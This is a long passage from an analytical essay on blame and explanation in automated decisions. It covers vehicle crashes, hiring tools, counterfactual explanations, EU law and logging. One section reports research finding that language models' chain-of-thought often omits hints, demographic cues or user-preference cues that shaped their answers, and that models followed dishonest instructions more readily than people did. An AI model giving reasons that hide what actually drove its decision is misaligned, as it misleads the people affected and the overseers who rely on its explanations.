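In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, flying too slowly and at too steep an angle for its wings to hold it up. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the stall warning started again. French investigators cited the crew's responses and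 training as well as the aircraft's feedback, while American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish does not deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but someone who deserves part of the blame can receive nearly all of it. People could blame the pilots knowing only that they had been flying the plane. To find out who else could have prevented the crash, investigators needed evidence about sensors, alarms and training, and the flight recorders were not recovered from the seabed until 2011.

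Moral crumple zones do not form after every failure. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The recruiter is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the application was on the screen and the recruiter could, in principle, have noticed that the score was wrong.

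Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Two fatal car crashes show how prosecutors and juries have treated similar facts.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

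The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late to avoid her by braking. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only soften the crash, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake instead. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

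Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might be charged. Investigators had not yet published anything about the software or the disabled brakes.

The NTSB later named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash.

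The NTSB does not assign fault or blame when it determines "probable cause", and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She sent the case back, recommending an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and from then on the criminal investigation was about Vasquez.

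Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The law journal commentary *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before then. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had sent her out without a second employee and that a crash was bound to happen.

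The two sides also disagreed about her phone use. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. If they were right, her employer's messages were part of the distraction.

It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible, since she was the last person who could have prevented the death and she was not looking. But no manager had to explain in court why Uber had removed the second safety driver and turned off Volvo's automatic braking. A camera filmed Vasquez looking away, which made her carelessness fairly easy to prove. The company's failings were spread over staffing plans and risk assessments that many people had a part in, and this problem of many hands probably protected those people from blame.

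### A jury divides the fault

A civil case in Florida ended differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

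In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the claim rested on two main design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do.

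Reuters (2025) reported that the jurors put the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla liable for a third of that, about $42.6 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The jurors assigned the other two thirds of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, but the verdict did not require him to pay anything because he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

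The two cases differ partly because the courts were answering different questions. The criminal case against Vasquez was about her own conduct, and Uber's part came up mainly as a reason for a lighter sentence. A product liability claim is about the maker's design, so the Florida plaintiffs could put Tesla's decisions before a jury. They also had the money and motive to pursue the claim for years.

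This route does not help everyone. Most people who have died in crashes involving Autopilot were the drivers themselves. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who is 67 per cent at fault collects nothing in most US states. If McGee had been injured himself, Tesla would usually have owed him nothing under the same division of fault, despite the same design defects.

Tesla's supporters think the jury should have blamed only the driver. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, stresses that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that verdicts like this one will discourage manufacturers from adding safety technology. These points are good reasons to give McGee the larger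 share of the blame but weaker reasons to give Tesla none, because the brief itself cites a Florida test based on how safely a product performs in any "reasonably foreseeable" use. Elish cites decades of research showing that people pay less attention as automation does more, so a distracted driver was foreseeable.

The verdict may not last, because Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court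 to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

### Blaming a nurse for a machine's mistake

Jurors in one case might not reflect how people generally assign blame when a human and a machine share a decision. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two online experiments with 780 people. Participants read a short story, or *vignette*, about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and misclassifies one, who dies. They rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

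The first experiment, with 260 people, varied only whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. People held the nurse about equally responsible when the nurse was in or on the loop, and much less responsible, by at least 1.39 standard deviations, when the nurse was out of it. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who read that the nurse was in or on the loop held the nurse more responsible than did about 92 per cent of those who read that the nurse was out of it.

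Therefore, if an employer had its recruiters monitor automatic rejections instead of approving each one, the public would probably blame them about as much, even though they would have less control.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met two conditions: tracking, which requires it to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing, which requires someone behind it to understand it. When the system failed these conditions, people blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they didn't blame the nurse less. The researchers call the effect on the IT staff and the board pronounced, yet it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. The nurse's position in relation to the loop affected how people judged the nurse far more than whether anyone understood the system.

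The participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the board more without blaming the nurse less. The Florida jury, however, had to divide 100 per cent of the fault, so every point it assigned to Tesla reduced McGee's share. Courts that divide fault this way may protect reviewers better than public opinion does, if the developer's failings are revealed at trial.

Vignettes are limited evidence of how courts or employers assign blame. A judge applies legal rules, and jurors hear weeks of evidence and have to reach agreement. An employer deciding whether to discipline a recruiter also has its own interests to protect. The stories told people what the system had done wrong and named all four parties, whereas a real complainant may know of only one. The experiments probably underestimate how much blame the nearest person gets, because people can't easily blame a board they don't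 know about. The findings also don't establish whom people ought to blame.

### What distance does for those in charge

A moral crumple zone harms the operator, and it may also change how the people above the operator behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested a related effect in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

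About 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about three-quarters of those who had to give the machine explicit rules. When people could instead set a general goal, on a dial between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five stayed honest. They could get the machine to misreport by choosing profit, without having to tell it to lie.

In other experiments, people gave written instructions either to another person or to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human helpers did. An organisation that replaces staff with software may therefore lose people who would have refused such instructions.

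The stakes in these experiments were small and nobody was visibly harmed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. They also measured cheating, not blame. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in hiring. Few managers would write down a rule to reject anyone who has taken time out to care for a child. A manager could more comfortably ask a vendor for a tool that finds people who will stay for years, without asking how it works. If the tool then penalises career breaks, the manager will not have ordered it, but the recruiter will have approved each result.

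Laws that require human review could make it easier to blame the reviewer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued from empirical evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes a flawed or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so officials adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. When a tool does harm, the vendor and the agency that chose it can shift responsibility to the person who has to work with it and was supposed to catch its mistakes.

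The Tempe crash fits this argument quite well, although Green was writing about government. Uber could switch off a working emergency brake because a safety driver was supposed to brake instead.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that one is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. This would put the burden of justification on the people with the most control over the system, while they can still decide against it.

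However, a weak check may be better than none. Even a reviewer who catches one bad rejection in ten spares some applicants, and an agency that cannot prove its oversight works might fully automate the decision if the law allows it. Green's proposal addresses this only if the agency must also justify using the algorithm without a reviewer. The second step of the argument also depends on courts and regulators. If they regularly treated a failed review as evidence against the employer that designed it, the employer could no longer avoid responsibility by appointing a reviewer.

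### When a reviewer deserves the blame

Some reviewers do deserve blame. Suppose a recruiter has ten minutes for each file, can see why the tool gave a low score, and can reverse the score without asking anyone, but approves the whole queue unread to leave early. This is ordinary carelessness, and calling the recruiter a moral crumple zone would wrongly excuse it.

The example works because the recruiter actually had time, information and authority. Information includes knowing how the tool tends to go wrong, since a recruiter who doesn't know that it penalises career breaks has no particular reason to check for this. Authority requires more than an override button, because a recruiter who fears the consequences of using it is not really free to disagree.

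Vasquez's case suggests that these three conditions are not quite enough. She could brake whenever she chose, the NTSB thought she would probably have had time, and it ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. But her job was to watch a car drive itself around a set route, and people's attention fades during that kind of task. So a fourth condition is that a reasonably careful person doing the same job would usually have caught the error. Employers can check this by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If nearly everyone who is trying misses a certain kind of error, it is unfair to single out whoever was on duty when it caused harm.

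A reviewer has to be compared with people who are trying, or a whole team of careless recruiters could excuse one another. The comparison excuses only lapses that the job makes likely. If Vasquez was watching television, as the authorities said, she chose to do something else during a task she knew could be a matter of life and death, and monotony is a poor excuse for that. If she was reading work messages, much more of the blame belongs to Uber.

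A reviewer who meets all four conditions is still to blame only for their own carelessness. The recruiter should answer for approving the queue without reading it, but the vendor should still answer for releasing a tool that penalised career breaks, and the employer for buying it without asking what it had learned. The employer can give its recruiters time and authority on its own, but it can tell them about the tool's likely errors only if the vendor discloses them or somebody tests for them.

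## Explaining and disclosing how an algorithm decides

If a screening tool penalises career breaks, a recruiter who knows this can watch for the mistake, and an applicant who knows it can make a specific complaint. Either could learn it from an explanation or from disclosure. An *explanation* is an account of why a system produced one particular output, such as an applicant's low score. *Disclosure* is published information about the system as a whole, such as its training data, test results and intended uses. The applicant needs an explanation to dispute a rejection, but a regulator deciding whether the tool should be sold needs disclosure, because the reasons for one score reveal little about how the tool scores other applicants.

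### Why people cannot see how a system works

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why algorithms are opaque. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people cannot read code. Finally, a machine-learning system may process so much data in such an unfamiliar way that even experts with full access cannot follow it.

Disclosure can end secrecy, but a technical file is of little use to an applicant who cannot read it. An applicant without technical expertise can understand a plain explanation of one score, and a vendor can give one without publishing the whole model. Neither disclosure nor explanation removes the opacity of machine learning itself. If the vendor published its neural network, everyone would have the same unreadable table of weights that its engineers have. Most explanation methods instead change the input and observe how the output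 changes. They produce a simplified account of how the system behaves, which may be wrong or incomplete.

The reason an algorithm is opaque matters, because a vendor has a better excuse for not explaining it if nobody can understand it than if the vendor chooses to keep it secret. A vendor that calls its tool a black box may simply be protecting a trade secret.

### The smallest change that would have altered the result

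A popular kind of explanation, the *counterfactual explanation*, tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, without describing the algorithm's inner workings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For example, a bank might tell a customer that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

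To find one, a computer searches for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. Training a model means keeping the examples fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its predictions fit. Here the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example, by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's score for that version, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first term penalises the gap between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and x. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

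Somebody has to decide how to measure distance, since months and years of experience are not on the same scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all factors, of |change in the factor| ÷ MAD of the factor

To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD), one takes the middle value of the factor, measures how far each person is from it, and takes the middle one of those distances. Adding up distances this way tends to produce explanations that change only one or two factors, which are easier to understand.

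Suppose, much simplified, that the screening tool adds two points for each year of experience and subtracts half a point for each month out of work. The applicant has five years' experience and a 24-month break, and scores 52. The employer's cut-off is 60. Four more years of experience would have made up the eight missing points, and so would a break 16 months shorter. If the MAD of experience is two years, the nearest counterfactual depends on how much breaks vary among the people in the vendor's data:

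| Change that raises the score from 52 to 60 | Distance if the MAD of breaks is 4 months | Distance if the MAD of breaks is 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Four more years of experience | 2 | 2 |
| A break 16 months shorter | 4 | 1.6 |

With the smaller variation, the employer would tell the applicant that they needed more experience, and with the larger one that their break was too long, even though the tool and the applicant are the same in both cases. If more than half of the people in the data have no break, the MAD of breaks is zero and the formula divides by zero, so whoever writes the software has to work around this. If they treat the distance as infinite, the explanation will never include a career break, however heavily the tool penalises it.

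Wachter and colleagues had similar problems when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. One distance measure produced absurd changes in earlier grades, including a negative grade average. After they rescaled the factors, most of the change was in the exam scores instead. For the two Black students in their examples, the final explanations also included being white as a change, which revealed that the predictions depended on race.

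### Two true explanations can point to different people

Both explanations of the applicant's score are true, but they lead to different complaints. If the employer mentions the career break, the applicant can ask why the vendor trained its tool on past hiring without checking whether it penalized career breaks. If the employer mentions experience, the obvious person to ask is the hiring manager who decided how much experience the job needed. The applicant may well accept the explanation about experience and not complain.

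An employer that can choose between explanations can therefore choose where the complaint goes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had identified as male, although that explanation changes only one factor and he has said that he prefers explanations that change fewer. Alice finds his answer reasonable, gets a raise and reapplies two years later.

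Wachter and colleagues warned that if a counterfactual explanation leaves out a characteristic such as race, this is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant. The explanation identifies some of the factors on which a decision depends, and others may have mattered just as much. There are usually many possible counterfactual explanations for the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten algorithms that generate them, and their explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset varied widely.

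Hinns and colleagues found that catching Bob would be very difficult, even for auditors with full access to the procedure. On the usual measures of quality, explanations from different legitimate methods often differed more from each other than honest explanations did from cherry-picked ones. A provider can also pick its rule for ranking explanations after seeing the results. In one of their examples, an explanation that involves gender ranks first if the rule is to change as few factors as possible, while one that leaves gender out ranks first on a standard measure of distance. Either rule would look respectable in a policy document. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than detection afterwards. If the employer had to commit to a rule before any applicant complained, it would at least be answerable for that rule.

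Even an honest employer has to make choices that affect what the applicant learns. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) chiefly argues that choosing which factors to highlight gives the decision-maker considerable power over the person affected. Some researchers try to make explanations more useful by leaving out changes that people cannot make. The applicant cannot shorten a past career break, so an explanation of this kind would recommend gaining experience but omit the penalty for the break, which is what made the rejection wrong.

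US credit law takes an older approach, requiring lenders to give people they turn down the principal reasons, usually no more than four, such as "length of employment". Official guidance suggests that a lender can find these by comparing the applicant with other people and listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons tell people what counted against them, while a counterfactual tells them what to change. Principal reasons are more useful for deciding who should answer for a decision, because people can question a factor they could never have changed. But the notices can be vague. A lender may write "length of residence" without stating whether it was too short or why it mattered.

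### Giving every factor a weight

Other methods assign a number to each factor instead of looking for a change that would reverse the decision. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and records the tool's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more importance to the copies most like the original. The formula's weights show how sensitive the score is to each factor for similar applicants.

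SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method that game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average score, adds the applicant's characteristics one at a time, and measures how much each one moves the score. Because a characteristic's effect can depend on which ones were added before it, SHAP averages the effect over every possible order.

LIME and SHAP can give different impressions even of the simple tool above. Near the applicant, LIME would recover the tool's formula, which adds two points for each year of experience and deducts half a point for each month of unemployment, so experience looks more important. For a simple additive score like this one, SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average. If the average applicant has eight years' experience and a six-month break, the average score is 67. This applicant's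 three fewer years of experience then lower the score by six points and the extra 18 months out of work lower it by nine, so the break looks more important. Both results are correct, because LIME measures how much the score would respond to a small change, while SHAP measures how the applicant came to score 15 points below average.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* notes that researchers have repeatedly found that the methods disagree about real models, which are not so simple. A dishonest vendor can also exploit the methods, because the altered copies of an applicant they use are often unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years' experience. Hinns and colleagues cite research showing that a model can discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP make it look unbiased, if it is built to behave differently on artificial cases.

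Explanation methods can be useful even when they disagree. If LIME, SHAP and several counterfactuals all point to the career break, the applicant has a good reason to ask about it. A single explanation that the employer chose and nobody else can reproduce is much weaker evidence, especially if it suits the employer.

### When the system writes its own reasons

Some screening tools use large language models, which can write out reasons in ordinary English. Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, a written line of reasoning that precedes the answer. An applicant can read it without any training, but it is a good explanation only if it includes the factors that influenced the answer, a property that researchers call *faithfulness*.

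To test this, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can run. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from about 40 per cent to 90 per cent, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

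In a rough keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An applicant would normally see only the final answer, so an employer that passes it on may leave out the most useful part. The exact rates are uncertain, because the overall results differed by up to 13 percentage points when Young classified the same responses in three ways.

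In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the hiring case. They gave seven language models, mostly from 2025, a job description and a CV, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They then changed one characteristic at a time, for example by replacing a first name or a pronoun. In several models, these changes shifted the share of candidates invited to interview by about three to five percentage points, in favour of women and of people with names common among Black Americans. When the decision changed, the models' stated reasons rarely included gender or race.

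In a similar test on loans, the researchers added one sentence about an applicant's religion to an otherwise identical file. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income. It approved the other, treating the same debt-to-income ratio as acceptable given the applicant's good credit. Each explanation looks sensible alone, and only someone who saw both files could tell that something was wrong. A rejected applicant has only one file, so they couldn't detect even a large effect. The effects in these tests were small, and roughly a third of those the researchers detected across all their tests had margins of error that included zero.

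In the most recent of these studies, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) looked at where an influence comes from. They tested 15 models with questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and gave each model clues about the user's views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others came from a tool that the model appeared to have used to look up emails, notes or browsing history. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw material from which the model had to infer the view.

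When an answer matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it. In all 15 models, such a record was 8 to 77 percentage points less common when the clue to the user's view came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. It was also less common when the model had to infer the view. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning barely changed the gap between messages and tools. Another AI model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher rates overall but found the same pattern.

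This makes it harder to attribute decisions to people. An employer might give an AI agent access to the hiring manager's old emails so that it can learn what the manager wants. If the agent learns from those emails to penalize career breaks, the manager has influenced every rejection that follows. Gema and colleagues found the fewest records of such an influence when it came from raw material that a model found through a tool. The applicant would read a fluent explanation that cites their lack of recent experience but contains nothing that connects the decision to the manager.

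### A customer refused a phone contract

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Court of Justice recognised one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had concluded that she could not afford the contract. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

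Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and added that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused because it thought the company had already done its duty, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision. When she challenged the refusal, the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received suggested her credit was very good, yet the assessment sent to the phone company had made her look unable to pay €10 a month.

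The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held instead that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. If the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one she had seen, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference too.

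A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's right to an explanation and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the authority or court must consider each case.

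The judgment deals well with secrecy and lack of expertise, since a company can neither use a trade secret to avoid explaining nor give someone mathematics they can't follow. It helps less with the disagreement between methods. If a company may choose which variations to describe, it could choose the harmless ones, as Bob did. The words "actually applied" should limit this, but a court can enforce them only if it finds out what the company left out.

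The right also covers only decisions that the GDPR treats as automated. In the hiring case, the employer would argue that its recruiter made the decision. The applicant would have to rely on the earlier SCHUFA ruling and reply that the recruiter nearly always followed the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids that dispute. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person approves them. Someone who is seriously affected by such a decision and believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Because it covers only high-risk systems, job applicants will probably have to wait until December 2027, when the postponed rules for employment start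 to apply.

Article 86 lets the applicant ask the employer for an explanation, which is a real improvement for someone who has never heard of the vendor. But the employer may not know why the vendor's tool produced the score. It could truthfully explain that the tool ranked the applicants and rejected everyone below 60, and that a recruiter confirmed the result, without mentioning career breaks. It is not yet clear whether a court would accept that as an account of the "main elements".

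### What companies and governments publish

Disclosure should help the employer ask better questions before it buys the tool. Many vendors now build their products on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model from another company, so part of the information has to come from that company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from and how people use their models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

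The 18-point drop is not an exact measure of how much transparency fell, because Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. They had also collected the information for six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 they had relied on reports from the companies. But some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

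The companies' scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they sign a contract. If so, employers have some power to demand answers, a power that job applicants lack. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Someone trying to find out why a hiring tool penalises career breaks would need to investigate its training data and actual use. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

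Governments have tried registers that list the algorithms public bodies use. The United Kingdom has a standard form for this, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and in 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that progress was slow, with only 33 records published by January of that year. An incomplete register can mislead people, because someone who finds no records for a department cannot tell whether it uses no algorithms or has not filled in the form.

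A register entry helps to attribute decisions if it names the supplier and the official in charge, because a person affected then knows whom to contact. Naming them requires no progress in machine learning and would help the job applicant more than a description of the neural network would. Private employers could do the same by naming the vendor in the rejection letter.

### Seeing a system without having power over it

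In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) argue that even if every company published everything, this would not make anyone accountable. They think that calls for transparency assume that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that understanding it will enable them to govern it. *Seeing without knowing* describes ten ways in which this reasoning can fail.

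Disclosing information about a system does not always help people understand it. A company can release so much material that nobody finds the important part, like an organisation that answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper. Code and data also provide only a snapshot of a system that may change next week. Looking at a system's parts may not reveal how it behaves once people start to use it. For example, a vendor's documents could describe a hiring tool perfectly without mentioning that recruiters at one employer approve nearly everything it recommends.

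Their more serious objection is that exposure works by shaming people or prompting someone to act, so it has little effect on an organisation that cannot be shamed and that no one has the power to punish. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have carried on despite repeated calls for transparency. Disclosure can even help such companies by shifting the work of oversight to individuals. If the vendor publishes a long report that no applicant reads, it can tell critics that the information was there all along. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the software, staff, customers and institutions as a whole instead of looking only inside the algorithm.

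CK's case is a good test of this argument. She had only a score and a vague statement about equal weighting, but these were enough for a court to see that the account she had been given did not match what had happened to her. This gave her grounds for a challenge that she could not have made from the refusal alone. Transparency therefore helped her before anyone had examined how the algorithm worked internally.

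But CK also relied on a data protection authority that could issue orders, judges who could demand an expert's opinion, and her own determination to fight for years over a contract worth €10 a month. Even then, she could not get the city to enforce the final court decision in her favour. Ananny and Crawford seem right that the power to hold a company to account has to come from something other than transparency. Their argument is weaker as a reason to demand less transparency, since the authority and the courts would have had little to act on if Dun & Bradstreet had been free to tell her nothing.

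These explanations are also limited in a way no court order can change, because they relate the decision only to the applicant's characteristics. A counterfactual search keeps the model fixed and changes only the applicant's details. In the example above, the applicant would also have passed if the employer had set its cut-off at 50, or if the vendor had trained the tool on different records, but the search tests neither change. LIME and SHAP likewise divide the score among the applicant's characteristics.

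The best possible explanation would therefore tell the applicant only that they did not get an interview because of the career break. The explanation of the score would be the same whether an engineer at the vendor decided to include breaks in employment, the tool learned the penalty from years of decisions by other employers' recruiters, or this employer asked for candidates who were unlikely to leave. It would also be the same if a manager had read a warning about the penalty and bought the tool anyway.

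## Using records to reconstruct who did what

To find out where the penalty for career breaks came from, an investigator needs records of who configured the tool, what they knew, and which version produced the score. Some are ordinary documents, such as contracts and test reports. Others are *logs*, which are automatic records of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, and of what people did in response.

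### What to record about one decision

In the hiring case, the relevant records would probably be split between two companies.

| Record | What it could show about the rejection | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the tool received the applicant's details correctly | Employer and vendor |
| Output | The score, and when the tool produced it | Employer and vendor |
| Model version | Which version of the tool to test | Vendor |
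| Instructions and settings | Who set the cut-off at 60, and what else they asked for | Employer |
| Permissions | Who could override a score or change the cut-off | Employer |
| Approval | Which recruiter confirmed the rejection, after how long, and what was on the screen | Employer |
| Training data and test results | Whether anyone knew about the penalty for career breaks | Vendor |

An investigator who has both the input and the model version can run the decision again. The simplified tool in the earlier example deducts half a point for each month out of work. The applicant scored 52 with a 24-month break, so the same version would give them 64 without it. That is above the cut-off, which would show that the break made the difference. A newer version couldn't show this, because the vendor might have changed the penalty in the meantime.

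Many companies do not keep enough records to reconstruct who did what. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article with Ana Jankov, that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or any later processing. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of large language models, that organisations routinely use these models without a named accountable person or a traceable record of how an output was produced.

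### The employer owes the explanation, but the vendor has the evidence

Article 12 of the AI Act, whose amended text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must identify the people who verified each result. The vendor of a hiring tool could therefore arguably comply without recording which recruiter approved a rejection.

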